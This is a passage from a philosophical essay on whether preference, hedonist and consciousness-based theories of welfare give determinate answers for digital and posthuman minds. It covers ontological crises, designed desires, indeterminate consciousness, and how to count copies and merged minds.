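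De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the two models divide time differently. Posthumans might well have new senses and think at different speeds. The corridor is an easy case, since five squares in a row are very similar to four. Nobody has used the method to restate a goal about atoms in terms of quantum theory, which was the problem he began with.

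Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around a house, using a model of the world made up of coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with particle physics, and the program crashes because the robot's goal needs a list of household objects as its input. People may be in a similar position. Dai points out that our everyday model is just as far from physics, since it divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and that our goals depend on this division. We can be selfish easily because we only have to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the rest, whereas a being that saw only particles would first need a detailed description of itself. We also think of pain as an amount attached to a person, but physics contains no such attachments.

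According to Dai, we cope by never fully changing models. We keep our everyday model and our goals, and consult physics for particular predictions, so we don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain or as oneself. Dai doubts that this can continue among people who have vast numbers of copies or belong to group minds without clear boundaries. A selfish run in the billion-run machine that was about to merge with ten others would have trouble identifying its own interests.

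One reader of Dai's post replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. That is fair, because physics explains apples without showing that they don't exist. The harder cases are somewhere between apples and ghosts, which don't exist. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that we mostly value things we infer from our model of the world rather than observe directly, such as trees and other people's happiness. We want other people to actually be happy, not just to look happy to us. But this assumes that something in the world corresponds to that part of our model. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants them to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as success. Trees are different because even an alien with a wholly foreign picture of the world could notice that examining one tree tells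 you a good deal about the next.

A rough test of the preference theorist's central concept is whether the features we associate with wanting occur together. In human beings they usually do. If you know that a man wants a drink, you can predict that he will look for one, choose it over other things, complain if someone takes it away, and feel some relief when he gets it. A designer could separate these features by building a system that reports wanting something but never pursues it and shows no change when it arrives. The word "want" would then not pick out a single pattern. The problem therefore extends beyond what preferences are about, because in some minds it may be unsettled which preferences there are.

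The obvious reply is that people often come through large changes of worldview. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the clear example of a believer who loses faith in God, whose old goals may stop making sense and who then rebuilds them. Dai thinks this case is too mild to prove much, since the new world differs from the old one only in having no God. That may understate the change, because, as a commenter observed, someone who ranked God's displeasure above every other evil would now have to decide everything by considerations that used to matter only as tie-breakers. Still, the former believer lives among the same people and objects as before.

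In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, William Gillis argues that people can cope with a shock to their worldview because they do not have one unified set of goals. Someone making coffee in the morning weighs things differently from the same person walking home in the evening. The shock affects all of these partial selves, but some still find something to care about, and the others gradually merge with them. Gillis accepts that our values drift as a result.

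If we survive this way, our survival is poor evidence that our old values had a correct translation. A family might tend its graves for centuries to keep the ancestors content, until its three children come to believe that the dead feel nothing. One stops tending the graves, another continues because for her it was always a way of remembering, and the youngest gives the money for their upkeep to a hospital in the ancestors' name. All three have come through the crisis, and each can sincerely say that their choice reflects what the family's values amounted to. Another commenter on Dai's post made the general point that the problem has too many solutions. If we require only that the robot keep collecting coins in its old surroundings, countless new goals meet that requirement.

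The available examples are also skewed towards easy cases. *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers usually choose crises that people would want to resolve in a fairly obvious way, and the same is probably true of the crises that have occurred so far. But even an easy case can show that the woman's preference rules out some futures, whether or not it can rank all the others. If a disaster had killed all her descendants before any of them became digital, she would not have got what she wanted on any reading of "home" or "descendant".

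### Desires made to be easy to satisfy

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the simplest form of the preference view, on which every satisfied desire is a benefit. Most defenders add that satisfying a stronger desire brings a larger benefit. A designer who took this literally would have no reason to improve the world, because she could build a mind with an overwhelming desire that one bit of its memory stay at zero, and that desire would be satisfied as long as nobody changed the bit.

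Parfit anticipated this in *Reasons and Persons* with the case of an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but every morning the addict wakes with an intense desire for another dose, and doses are always at hand. If we add up satisfied desires, addiction improves the addict's life enormously. Parfit proposed asking instead which whole life a person would prefer, and most of us would prefer not to become addicts. That works for us because the drug didn't produce our preferences about whole lives. But the designer could give the mind she creates a preference for the whole life it is going to have.

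In the billion-run machine, each run can do this to itself. Suppose one run wants to prove a theorem, with strength 10. It can do the work, or it can delete that desire and install a desire of strength s about its memory bit. How well it does depends on which desires we count, and on how strong it makes the new one. If an unmet desire counts as a loss equal to its strength, the scores are:

| Desires that count | Proves the theorem | Rewrites itself, s = 15 | Rewrites itself, s = 100 |
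|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original desire | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Every desire it ever has | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| Only desires it has at the end | 10 | 15 | 100 |

If we count every desire, rewriting becomes the better choice once s exceeds 20. Human cases do not settle which row to use. A contented accountant is no worse off because at six he wanted to be an astronaut, which favours the bottom row. But the widow's doubts about a public memorial make sense only if a desire can still count when nobody has it any more. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers people whose preferences depend on the life they end up leading, and concludes that what matters is how they feel about that life while they lead it. By that standard, the run that rewrites itself is no worse off for having done so.

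The numbers assigned to the strength of desires are doubtful too. We judge how much a person wants something partly by what they would give up for it. A mind with one desire, permanently satisfied, has nothing to give up, so it is hard to see what would make the strength of its desire 100 rather than 15. The designer could write "100" in a file, but that would not settle how strong the desire is, just as a person could not settle the strength of their own desire by writing a number in a diary.

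People who study poverty and oppression call a milder form of this problem adaptive preferences. A girl who grows up where girls cannot go to school may come to want no schooling. She has what she wants, but most people think something has still gone wrong. A preference theorist can say that her desire should carry little weight because it adapted to her lack of options and would change if she had more. The designed desire of the mind with the memory bit passes this test, because the mind would still want only its bit if we offered it schools, friends and access to the whole galaxy.

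If we instead discounted any desire that someone else implanted, a mind built from scratch would have no desires that count, even if it wanted friendship and knowledge. The rule would also have to distinguish designing a mind from bringing up a child, since evolution and our parents gave us most of our desires. Perhaps we should discount a desire only if the designer chose it because it was easy to satisfy. But a programming accident could produce an identical mind, and it would be odd if the accidental mind's life went better than the designed one's.

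Another option is to exclude desires that are not worth having. John Rawls described a gifted man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass on lawns. Heathwood sees no reason why such a man would have to lose this desire if he were fully informed. Excluding the desire because counting grass is not a good thing to do replaces the preference view with something like an objective list.

The remaining response is to accept the result. Heathwood points out that one can criticise the grass-counter's desire on moral or aesthetic grounds while agreeing that he is no worse off for having it. This is easy to accept for one eccentric, but much harder when the same reasoning favours filling the reachable universe with memory bits. Still, the preference theorist has a principled reason to resist exceptions. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces the view to the intuition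 that we should not judge a life by ends completely alien to the person living it, and every exception brings in some outside standard.

So the simplest preference view gives a clear answer about desires designed to be easily satisfied, but few people can believe it. Any indeterminacy arises when we try to repair the view, because repairs with much the same implications for human beings have very different implications for designed minds.

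### Asking a better-informed self

The most discussed repair is the proposal that what is good for a person is what they would want with full information. Heathwood imagines someone longing for a slice of cherry pie who does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he probably would not want it.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) traces how philosophers strengthened this idea step by step. The person needs information about the alternatives as well as the pie, and the intelligence to understand it. For some choices they also need experience, since nobody knows what effect a film will have on them until they have seen it. But the informed person may then be very different from the original. James Griffin's example was caviar, which someone with an educated palate wants and someone without one would not enjoy. Peter Railton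 therefore proposed that a person's good is what their informed self would want their actual self to want. The informed self acts as an adviser, who can enjoy caviar but still recommend the pie to an actual self without the allergy.

David Enoch questioned the authority of the adviser's wishes by comparing the procedure to putting fresh batteries in a watch. Fresh batteries make sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it noon, there would be no reason to prefer a reading with good batteries. Likewise, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information lets us desire the option itself and not a mistaken picture of it, as when a taster cleans her palate between ice creams. This seems right, but it means that information does not solve the problem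 of designed desires, because the mind with the memory bit already has an accurate picture of what it wants.

Sobel had earlier been one of the account's main critics, calling the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Connie Rosati published a related attack the following year. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains the central difficulty by contrasting flavours of ice cream with whole lives. Trying licorice does not change the tastes by which one will judge peach. But to appreciate from the inside a life of deep sympathy for others, or one of resolute insensitivity to them, one has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could be both sorts would have to be so changeable that no stable personality was left to prefer one life to the other.

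Sobel considered a way round this, which crazy88 and a co-author describe in a LessWrong essay. The adviser lives one life, undergoes amnesia, lives the next with a fresh mind, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. A person's informed self at 20 might also give different advice from their informed self at 60, and it is not obvious which one to believe.

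Shemmer thinks this objection succeeds against the account as usually stated, but Norlin says Rosati has shown only that imagining such an adviser raises vexing problems, not that one is impossible. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues against Rosati that a good enough memory would let a single adviser appreciate very different viewpoints. In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer gwern surveys several such replies, including Anton Tupa's suggestion that an adviser could assess a life from a sufficiently complete description, without adopting its point of view. Tupa's suggestion is plausible for the medical facts about a life, but much less plausible for what it is like to be devout.

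Advisers may disagree even when they can hold all the information. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. That adviser recommends conversion, while another who had the same evidence and did not convert presumably would not. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent does not help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the other person, and the adviser was supposed to define that good.

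In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament of advisers, in which many simulated versions of the person, developing from different ages along different paths, vote and bargain. They present this only as a way to estimate what is good for someone, and concede that it might fail as a definition. An imperfect parliament may come usefully close if there is an independent fact to estimate, but if the vote is what makes one life better than another, then whoever allocates the seats decides the answer.

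We can still compare lives when the difference is plain. A reader of gwern's survey described Alice, who spends the single day of her life with a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by baboons. Any adviser would choose Alice's day. Another reader proposed that two lives are incomparable when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about them, and defended this by noting that "bald" has borderline cases too. But the comparison with baldness suggests instead that it is indeterminate which life is better. Each adviser is like one way of making "better for me" precise, and here those ways conflict.

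Posthuman lives seem at first only to enlarge the old difficulty. To know what it is like to merge with another mind, a human adviser would have to acquire abilities that no human has, and might end up with little in common with the person asking. That would strengthen Rosati's other objection, as Norlin reports it, that a person who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them. But the deep convert and the lifelong sceptic are already in this position, and digital minds could even make Sobel's procedure practical by saving, deleting and restoring the memories of each life they try.

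The new problem is that the adviser can be designed. Sobel (2009) explains that full-information accounts are rooted in John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which says we should trust the preference of someone fully acquainted with both options. Some people can judge between human lives in this way, though imperfectly, such as those who have left a religious order or gained their sight as adults. A posthuman who remembered being human would seem to be an ideal judge. But whoever made the posthuman could also have made it love its new condition, or set how vividly it remembers the old one. If it says that it would never go back, we learn about its design but perhaps nothing about which life is better.

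The account is also too narrow for longtermists' purposes, because it ranks only the lives open to one individual. A posthuman deciding whether to merge with a friend could consult a better-informed version of itself, and on many choices every such version might agree. But most beings in a posthuman future would never have been human, and most people in a human future would never become posthuman. No individual has both futures among their options, so even perfect advice to everyone would not settle how to compare the two.

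## Do pleasure and suffering have a clear meaning in minds very unlike ours?

A hedonist can compare a human future with a posthuman one just by how much pleasure and suffering each contains, so she doesn't need to find anyone who could live in both. If a mind's only desire is that one bit of its memory stay at zero, she can say that satisfying the desire has no value unless it brings pleasure. But she has to know which beings feel anything, and that question may not always have an answer.

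Philosophers call feeling, in this broad sense, phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to smell coffee or have a toothache. Being awake is not enough for phenomenal consciousness. Birch (2022) points out in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* that patients in a vegetative state still sleep and wake, but this leaves open whether they feel anything.

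Responding to rewards is not enough either. Birch describes an experiment in which larger sums of money seemed to motivate people more than smaller ones, even when people were not consciously aware of the amounts shown. If so, the brain can rank outcomes without feeling. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, also ranks outcomes, and most people assume it feels nothing.

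More complex behaviour is better evidence. After the biologist Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid, they groomed the injection site, and a local anaesthetic stopped the grooming. They also came to prefer chambers where they had received the anaesthetic. Many animal-welfare scientists would count this as evidence of pain, but a sceptic can accept these findings and still ask whether the octopuses felt anything. The same behaviour would be weaker evidence of pain in a digital mind, because a designer could have programmed it directly.

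### A different state that does the same work

Most people assume that the sceptic's question has an answer and that a great deal depends on it. Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, argues that materialists should doubt whether so much depends on it. Materialists, in his sense, think consciousness is a complex physical or functional property and nothing more. His argument runs:

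1. If materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical or functional property.
2. Introspection does not reveal that complexity, so having experiences does not tell us what consciousness is.
3. How important a complex property is depends on its actual nature, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
4. So someone who understood that nature from the outside could judge the importance of consciousness better than we can by having it.
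5. From the outside, some states that do similar work in other beings would look just as important, although they are not consciousness.
6. So materialists have reason to think that consciousness is not uniquely important.

Suppose scientists discover that human consciousness is a synchronised firing of neurons, at 40 cycles a second, that combines information from different parts of the brain. An alien with no neurons combines information in some other way and uses the result to remember, plan and avoid injury. Suppose also that the alien's state is too unlike ours to count as consciousness. Geoffrey Lee calls such a state "quasi-conscious". A scientist who understood both designs completely, but had never had an experience, would see two solutions to the same problem and nothing that marked ours out as special.

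He makes a similar point about small differences. Suppose lobsters only just count as conscious under our concept, and another community has a slightly narrower concept that excludes them. Its members agree that it is wrong to boil a conscious animal, but they boil lobsters. If the two boundaries are equally natural, it is hard to say what they have missed, even though we would like to say they have missed what matters.

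On this view, "Is it conscious?" can have a correct but unimportant answer. Parfit thought some questions about personal survival were empty, but he refused to say the same about pain. He thought that a wounded, writhing creature from another planet might be in agony or might be an unfeeling machine, and that these are quite different possibilities.

A materialist could try to avoid the conclusion by counting the alien as conscious. Lee replies that the concept of consciousness might then have to be extremely broad. A human baby and a sophisticated android might each resemble an adult human in a different way, but have in common only some very abstract organisation that a bumblebee or a smartphone also has. If consciousness were that abstract, we would have a new reason to doubt its importance.

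John Hawthorne objects, more worryingly, that Lee's method would make almost anything look unimportant. If truth is a complex relation between sentences and the world, there are many slightly different relations, and an outside observer might see nothing special about the one we call truth. Yet a man who hears that his hair is on fire cares whether this is true, not whether the sentence stands in one of those other relations to the world. Lee replies that each concept must be examined separately, and that nobody has explained how insight from the inside is supposed to work.

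The fifth step matters most for hedonism, but Lee defends it only for explanatory importance. He argues that consciousness does not stand out in explanations of what we think and do, and he leaves its moral importance for other work. Pain might be bad because of how it feels, even if another state would explain a scream equally well. Lee does suggest that the two kinds of importance are connected. We deny that an unfeeling robot's pain would be bad because we think it would be nothing like real pain, and his argument challenges the belief that the two are so different.

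### Two candidates for one word

David Papineau, another materialist, thinks that in some cases the question of whether a being is conscious has no answer, a conclusion that would trouble a hedonist more. Birch develops this argument for materialists who hold that our concept of consciousness does not define it by function or physical make-up. They think we form the concept by attending to our own experiences and thinking, in effect, "that sort of thing".

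In human beings, at least two properties fit that thought equally well. One is a high-level function, such as making information available to many parts of the mind at once. The other is the particular arrangement of neurons that performs this function in mammals. Every human experience has both properties, so we can't tell which one we mean by attending to our own experiences. But birds, fish, octopuses and future robots might have the function without the mammalian neurons. If they do, and Papineau is right, it is indeterminate whether they are conscious.

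Peter Carruthers compares the concept of consciousness to the phrase "that sort of neighbourhood". A woman uses the phrase for places with little poverty and few guns, which go together in her home town. To find out what she means, we could take her to a country where they don't go together and see which places she applies it to. We cannot run the same test for consciousness, because nobody can inspect an octopus's mental state from the inside and report whether it is "that sort of thing".

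Nicholas Shea suggests choosing the candidate that best explains why our inferences succeed. If the woman often infers that litter in such neighbourhoods will soon disappear, and she is usually right because poverty there is low, then low poverty is the better candidate for what she means. We make a similar inference about consciousness when we expect that someone who consciously sees a thing will probably remember it. Birch doubts that Shea's test helps here, because the function and the neurons explain the success of this inference equally well, at different levels of detail. We could decide between them by checking whether the inference also works for robots, but we would first have to know whether the robots were conscious.

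Papineau's indeterminacy is a much larger problem than ordinary vagueness. The mammalian brain evolved gradually, so there were probably some borderline cases of consciousness, but few living animals have to be borderline cases. Papineau's indeterminacy covers most of the animal kingdom and possibly every digital mind. It would affect even an exact digital copy of a human brain, which might perform all the same functions but would contain no neurons. The copy could complain of a toothache just as the person would, and there might still be no fact about whether it was in pain.

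The argument does not apply directly to dualists, who believe that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Their concept of consciousness can refer to that extra property, so each being either has it or lacks it, although dualists may have no way to find out which.

### What Birch thinks this does to practical ethics

Birch starts from the principle that interests which register in conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. If it is indeterminate whether fish are conscious, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve that priority, but people still have to decide how to treat fish. Birch considers four rules for deciding and finds a serious problem with each:

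- *Choose either answer and stick to it.* This applies Williams's work on indeterminate obligations. A person could permissibly decide that no bird, fish or robot is conscious, and that one arbitrary choice would then govern an enormous number of later ones.
- *Treat every indeterminate case as conscious wherever it might suffer.* Someone who could save only one of two beings from torture would then have no reason to favour the one that was definitely conscious.
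- *Do the same, but always put definitely conscious beings first.* This favours beings that happen to have neurons like ours.
- *Do the same, but only give definitely conscious beings extra weight.* This has a milder form of the same bias, and there seems to be no non-arbitrary way to set the weight.

Birch illustrates the bias by imagining a species of bird that evolves a human-level ability to reflect. The birds form their own concept by attending to their own experiences, and it is indeterminate whether that concept applies to mammals. Under any of these rules except the second, they could rank our suffering below their own. Digital minds could reason the same way, and in many long-run futures they would greatly outnumber us.

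Birch does not treat these consequences as evidence against materialism, since a view can be both unwelcome and true. A materialist could avoid them by rejecting the principle about priority, but that principle is very plausible.

### Why consciousness seems to matter

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, gives a reason to keep tying welfare to experience. Suppose God tells you that in 24 hours you will become a zombie, a being that behaves and functions exactly as you do but has no experiences. The zombie will live for 900 years, grow rich and write a book that transforms philosophy. If you cared only about your own welfare, this would be little comfort. If the devil then threatened to destroy the zombie after a week or two and replace it with a perfect replica, you would hardly care.

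Kriegel concludes that a zombie's life is neither good nor bad for the zombie. He distinguishes this from a life whose good and bad experiences exactly cancel out, which has a value of zero for the person living it, while a zombie's life has no such value at all. This distinction affects average welfare but not total welfare. Suppose ten billion digital beings join ten billion people who each have a welfare of 50. The average falls to 25 if each digital being has a welfare of zero, but stays at 50 if the digital beings have no welfare level.

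Andrew Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) defends a general theory that would explain this result. On this theory, to have a welfare level just is to be conscious. It makes sense to ask whether a dog's life is worth living, but not whether a houseplant's is, or whether you are better off than McDonald's. Lee argues that if plants had a welfare because they can flourish, livers, beehives and corporations would have one too.

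Lee's theory also gives a welfare level of zero to a being that could only experience a neutral grey. He compares the being to a photon, which has an electric charge of zero, unlike the number three, which has no charge at all.

Kriegel thinks such a theory needs a deeper explanation. If knowledge or achievement is good for a person in itself, as some objective list theorists believe, it is unclear why it would not be good for a zombie too. Andrew Lee replies with another comparison from physics. An object's mass determines its weight only if gravity acts on it. In the same way, perhaps satisfied desires or knowledge raise a being's welfare only if the being is conscious. Kriegel prefers a similar view, that experience "unlocks" the value of other things, though he admits that it is mysterious what those things have before anyone experiences them.

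Chalmers argues in *Sentience and Moral Status* that hedonists are wrong about which minds matter morally. He imagines philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and pursue projects such as advancing science, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. If hedonism is true, a galaxy full of Vulcans has no value in itself. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill even one to save an hour's drive, and roughly as bad as killing a human being.

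He supports this with the case of people whose feelings are extremely faint. If their lives matter as much as anyone's, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make such a difference. If their lives matter much less, then people with milder emotions matter less than people with strong ones, which few would accept. A hedonist could reply that the value of a life is different from the wrongness of ending it, but she would still have to say that nothing is ever good for a Vulcan.

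Chalmers is less certain about zombies. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. But he would sacrifice one conscious chicken to save a whole planet of zombies, partly because he might be wrong about zombies and the stakes would be so high.

These cases show how firmly we connect welfare with consciousness, but they do not refute Geoffrey Lee. Each requires us to imagine, from the inside, the difference between having experiences and having none, and he denies that such imagining is a good guide to how much the difference matters. His own method has the opposite weakness, because an observer who has never felt pain may be missing the best evidence that pain is bad. Andrew Lee's theory does not remove Papineau's indeterminacy, since he takes no position on what consciousness is. If it is indeterminate whether a digital mind is conscious, on his theory it is also indeterminate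 whether the mind has a welfare level.

### Standing without feeling

We may owe something to beings whose lives cannot go well or badly for them. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) takes up Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality, concern for how others' lives go and respect for their authority to run their own lives, even badly. A dog plausibly has a claim only to concern, and Mogensen argues that there could also be beings with a claim only to respect.

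Mogensen's example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate and coherent beliefs about what is worth doing, and acts on them. She understands the facts that bear on her choices, and nobody has manipulated her into the values she acts on. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, though nothing in the description implies that she has emotions, moods, pleasures or pains.

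He also argues that without such states she has no welfare. Most theories of welfare seem to require such states, and whatever is good for someone should be able to move that person. Suppose a lawyer sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but whenever he visits one, he is glum and finds it hard to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks the lawyer is wrong about what is good for him.

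Mogensen argues that Artemis could have reasons to act even if she has no feelings. Feelings can make an action sensible, but so can a belief that it will do some good, and Artemis has such beliefs. She therefore differs from the man Quinn described, who has a brute urge to switch on any radio that is off, though he gets no enjoyment from it and sees no point in it. His urge explains what he does but does not make it sensible.

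Mogensen says that some plausible views imply that only conscious beings can be autonomous. If those views are right, his argument would protect Vulcans but not zombies, and the doubts about consciousness would return. Digital minds also raise a difficulty about Artemis's history. A mind whose designer gave it values it can never shed does not clearly meet Mogensen's description, though he offers that description as sufficient for autonomy, not as necessary.

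### The state of the question in 2026

Philosophers and scientists still have no agreed theory of consciousness. In *AI and Consciousness*, a sceptical survey circulated in draft in late 2025, Eric Schwitzgebel predicts that we will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others. He expects that we will not know which theories are right, and he thinks none of the standard arguments for or against AI consciousness does much to resolve the question. The systems' own reports will not settle it, because a program that has learned to imitate human conversation would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

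Schwitzgebel has also argued that consciousness can have borderline cases, so in his view, whether a system is conscious may be indeterminate rather than just unknown. He and Mara Garza have recommended that developers avoid creating systems whose moral standing is in serious doubt. If we gave such systems full rights, we might sacrifice human interests for machines that feel nothing, but if we refused, we might mistreat machines that are in fact people.

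Chalmers thinks engineers may give machines conscious perception and thought before pleasure or pain, because they have a better idea of how to build perception and thought. The first conscious machines might therefore be much like Vulcans. A company that accepted hedonism could regard them as tools, and on his view that might be a moral catastrophe.

### A future full of digital minds

Imagine three futures and, for now, leave aside how to count digital minds and how long their pleasures last. In one there are only human beings, whose pleasures exceed their pains by 100 units. In another there are only digital minds, whose states would add up to 1,000 units if they are real pleasures. The last future contains both populations, and neither makes the other worse off. A hedonist would value them as follows:

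| Future | If the function is enough for feeling | If feeling requires neurons like ours |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 100 |
| Digital minds only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both | 1,100 | 100 |

If one column is correct but nobody knows which, the hedonist can treat the choice as a gamble. Let p be the probability that the function is enough. The digital future has an expected value of 1,000p, which is greater than 100 whenever p is more than 0.1. Evidence about consciousness would be extremely valuable, and so would a delay to collect it. If no possible evidence could settle the matter, as Ned Block has argued about a similar case, she would still have to act on her best estimate of p.

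If it is indeterminate which column is correct, p is not the probability of anything. The columns then represent two ways of making "feeling" precise. The digital future is better than the human one in only one column, so neither future is determinately better, and waiting for science to decide would be a mistake. But in both columns, the future with both populations is better than the purely digital one and at least as good as the human one. The hedonist can therefore be confident that adding happy digital minds would not make a human future worse, but she cannot be confident of this about replacing people with them. For the same reason, adding digital minds in apparent agony could never make a future better.

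Consciousness might also not be what matters. If Geoffrey Lee's argument extends to morality, a digital mind's equivalent of pleasure could be worth as much as ours even if it is not conscious. The digital future might then be worth 1,000 in either column. Instead of asking whether digital minds are conscious, we would have to ask how closely a state must resemble pleasure to count, and Lee's argument provides no cut-off.

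If Mogensen is right, digital agents without feelings could have a claim to respect even though they add nothing to total welfare. This would not obviously give us a reason to create more of them, but it would limit what anyone may do to those that exist. Someone who ranked futures only by total welfare would see no difference between a future in which these agents ran their own lives and one in which their makers used them as tools.

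## Can welfare be added up across copies, merged minds and different speeds?

Suppose we knew that every run in the billion-run machine was conscious and enjoying itself. To add the machine's welfare to everyone else's, we would still have to know how many beings the machine contained, how long their pleasures lasted, and how those pleasures compared with ours.

The counting problem already arises for language models. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a network. These could be counted as one agent or seventeen. A single model can also hold many conversations at once, on computers in different places. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), if such systems are conscious, there might be one subject for each active conversation or one for each persistent virtual instance. *Where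 is the Mind?* (2026) raises the question of whether one mind always lasts through a whole conversation.

### Two runs of the same mind

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two physically identical brains that go through exactly the same states. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, there are two experiences, while according to Unification, there is one experience with two physical bases. The question is about the number of experiences rather than the number of people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

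Bostrom accepts Duplication, mainly because Unification has consequences that are hard to believe:

- Someone who copied a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so a hedonist would have no reason to object.
- If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Nobody could then cause a pain that would not have existed anyway.
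- In such a universe, some observers mistakenly measure the background radiation at 3.1 kelvin, but far more correctly measure it at 2.7. That is why our own reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If each possible experience occurred only once, mistaken readings would be as common as correct ones.
- Your brain might stop producing experiences at 10:34 tonight because it had entered states that another brain went through long ago in a distant galaxy.

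A physicalist might say that the dispute is only about words, because both sides agree on every physical fact. Bostrom replies that the question has content because of its links with ethics and evidence. This is reasonable, but if we conclude that there are two experiences partly because copying agony is wrong, we cannot then use the number of experiences as independent proof that it is wrong.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap them piece by piece until all their matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side, yet there would be no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about persons, and that there are two streams of experience throughout, however we describe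 the swap.

A better argument for Unification appears in Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2017). Perhaps conscious experience depends only on how a system processes information. Two computers running the same program process information in the same way, so it is unclear why the number of computers should affect the experience. A defender of Duplication can answer that the number affects how many times the experience occurs, but not what it is like.

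Kent also points out that the number of experiences does not determine their value. Suppose Alice and many other 21-year-olds are dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. We can give N different people a happy simulated life each, or run Alice's life N times. The simulations are sealed off from the world, and no simulated Alice knows about the others. Scanning one brain is cheaper than scanning N, so if every run has the same value, we should choose Alice. Many people would resist this conclusion. Some think N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, which Kent calls replication inferiority. Others think repeating her life adds nothing, which Kent calls replication futility. Someone who accepts Duplication can still hold either view, because they can believe that the second run really happens and still think it adds less value, or none.

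An eleventh orange pleases us less because we have already had ten. This usual reason for diminishing value does not apply to copies of Alice, since no one tires of them as their number grows. Kent still finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion Alices is less good than creating a billion different people. It may also seem unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none.

These intuitions are much weaker when the lives are bad. If Alice's life were one of constant agony, most people would think that running it a billion times was worse than running it once. But someone who discounts only happy copies has to accept that a billion happy runs of one life cannot make up for a thousand miserable runs of another, even if the happy life is as good as the miserable one is bad.

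Kent shows why a rule that counts exact copies only once would not work. Suppose that in each run, one pixel of Alice's visual field briefly has a slightly different shade. No two runs are identical, so the rule would count a billion lives where before it counted one, but a pixel cannot matter that much. Anyone who discounts exact copies therefore has to discount near copies too, and needs a measure of how similar two lives are. That measure might also apply to beings that already exist, since the lives of two worker ants may hardly differ. In a large enough population, the same could be true of people.

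### Between one mind and two

Bostrom describes how one computer running a mind could gradually become two. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation through the computer, splitting every wire lengthwise, and then moves the two halves apart. If there are two experiences at the end, the second must have begun when the insulation went in, because moving two circuits that are already separate adds no experience. But no current was flowing between the two halves before, so the insulation changed only what would have happened if something had blocked one half of a wire.

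The engineer could also insulate one component at a time. Once the separated part is large enough to produce a fragment of the experience by itself, Bostrom thinks, that fragment occurs twice. Or the engineer could put leaky insulation everywhere, which lets each signal across with probability P, and slowly reduce P from 1 to 0, so that no part of the experience doubles before any other. Bostrom suggests that the number of experiences could then be fractional, such as 1.78. The subject would notice no difference. If the experience is painful, a fall from 2 to 1.78 would reduce the amount of pain just as a fall from two sufferers to one would, but by less.

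The puzzle also arises for a single computer whose parts are so unreliable that it runs the program correctly only by luck. Rejecting Duplication therefore does not avoid the puzzle.

Bostrom allows that it may instead be indeterminate whether there is one experience or two. A fractional count would then be only one of several ways to make our ordinary concept of a mind precise. For example, when P is one half, the rule 2 − P gives 1.5 minds and the rule 2 − P² gives 1.75. We could safely pick a rule by convention here, since any sensible rule gives an answer between one and two, and most other uncertainties about digital minds are far larger.

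### Splitting and merging

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined that surgeons move each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. As Kent quotes him, he concluded that he would be neither, but that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because his relation to each of them "contains what fundamentally matters". Parfit thought that in other cases the question of who is who may have no answer, as with the club that stopped meeting, and that we can leave it open without missing anything that matters.

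Kent asks whether Parfit thought two lives were worth more than one. Parfit noticed that if he divided, his two successors would live twice as many years between them, and he accepted that this might be a reason to prefer division. He still judged division only about as good as survival, which Kent reads as an inclination towards replication futility. The evidence for this reading is thin, because Parfit was asking how he should regard his own division, not how much good it would do in total, and his successors would lead different lives.

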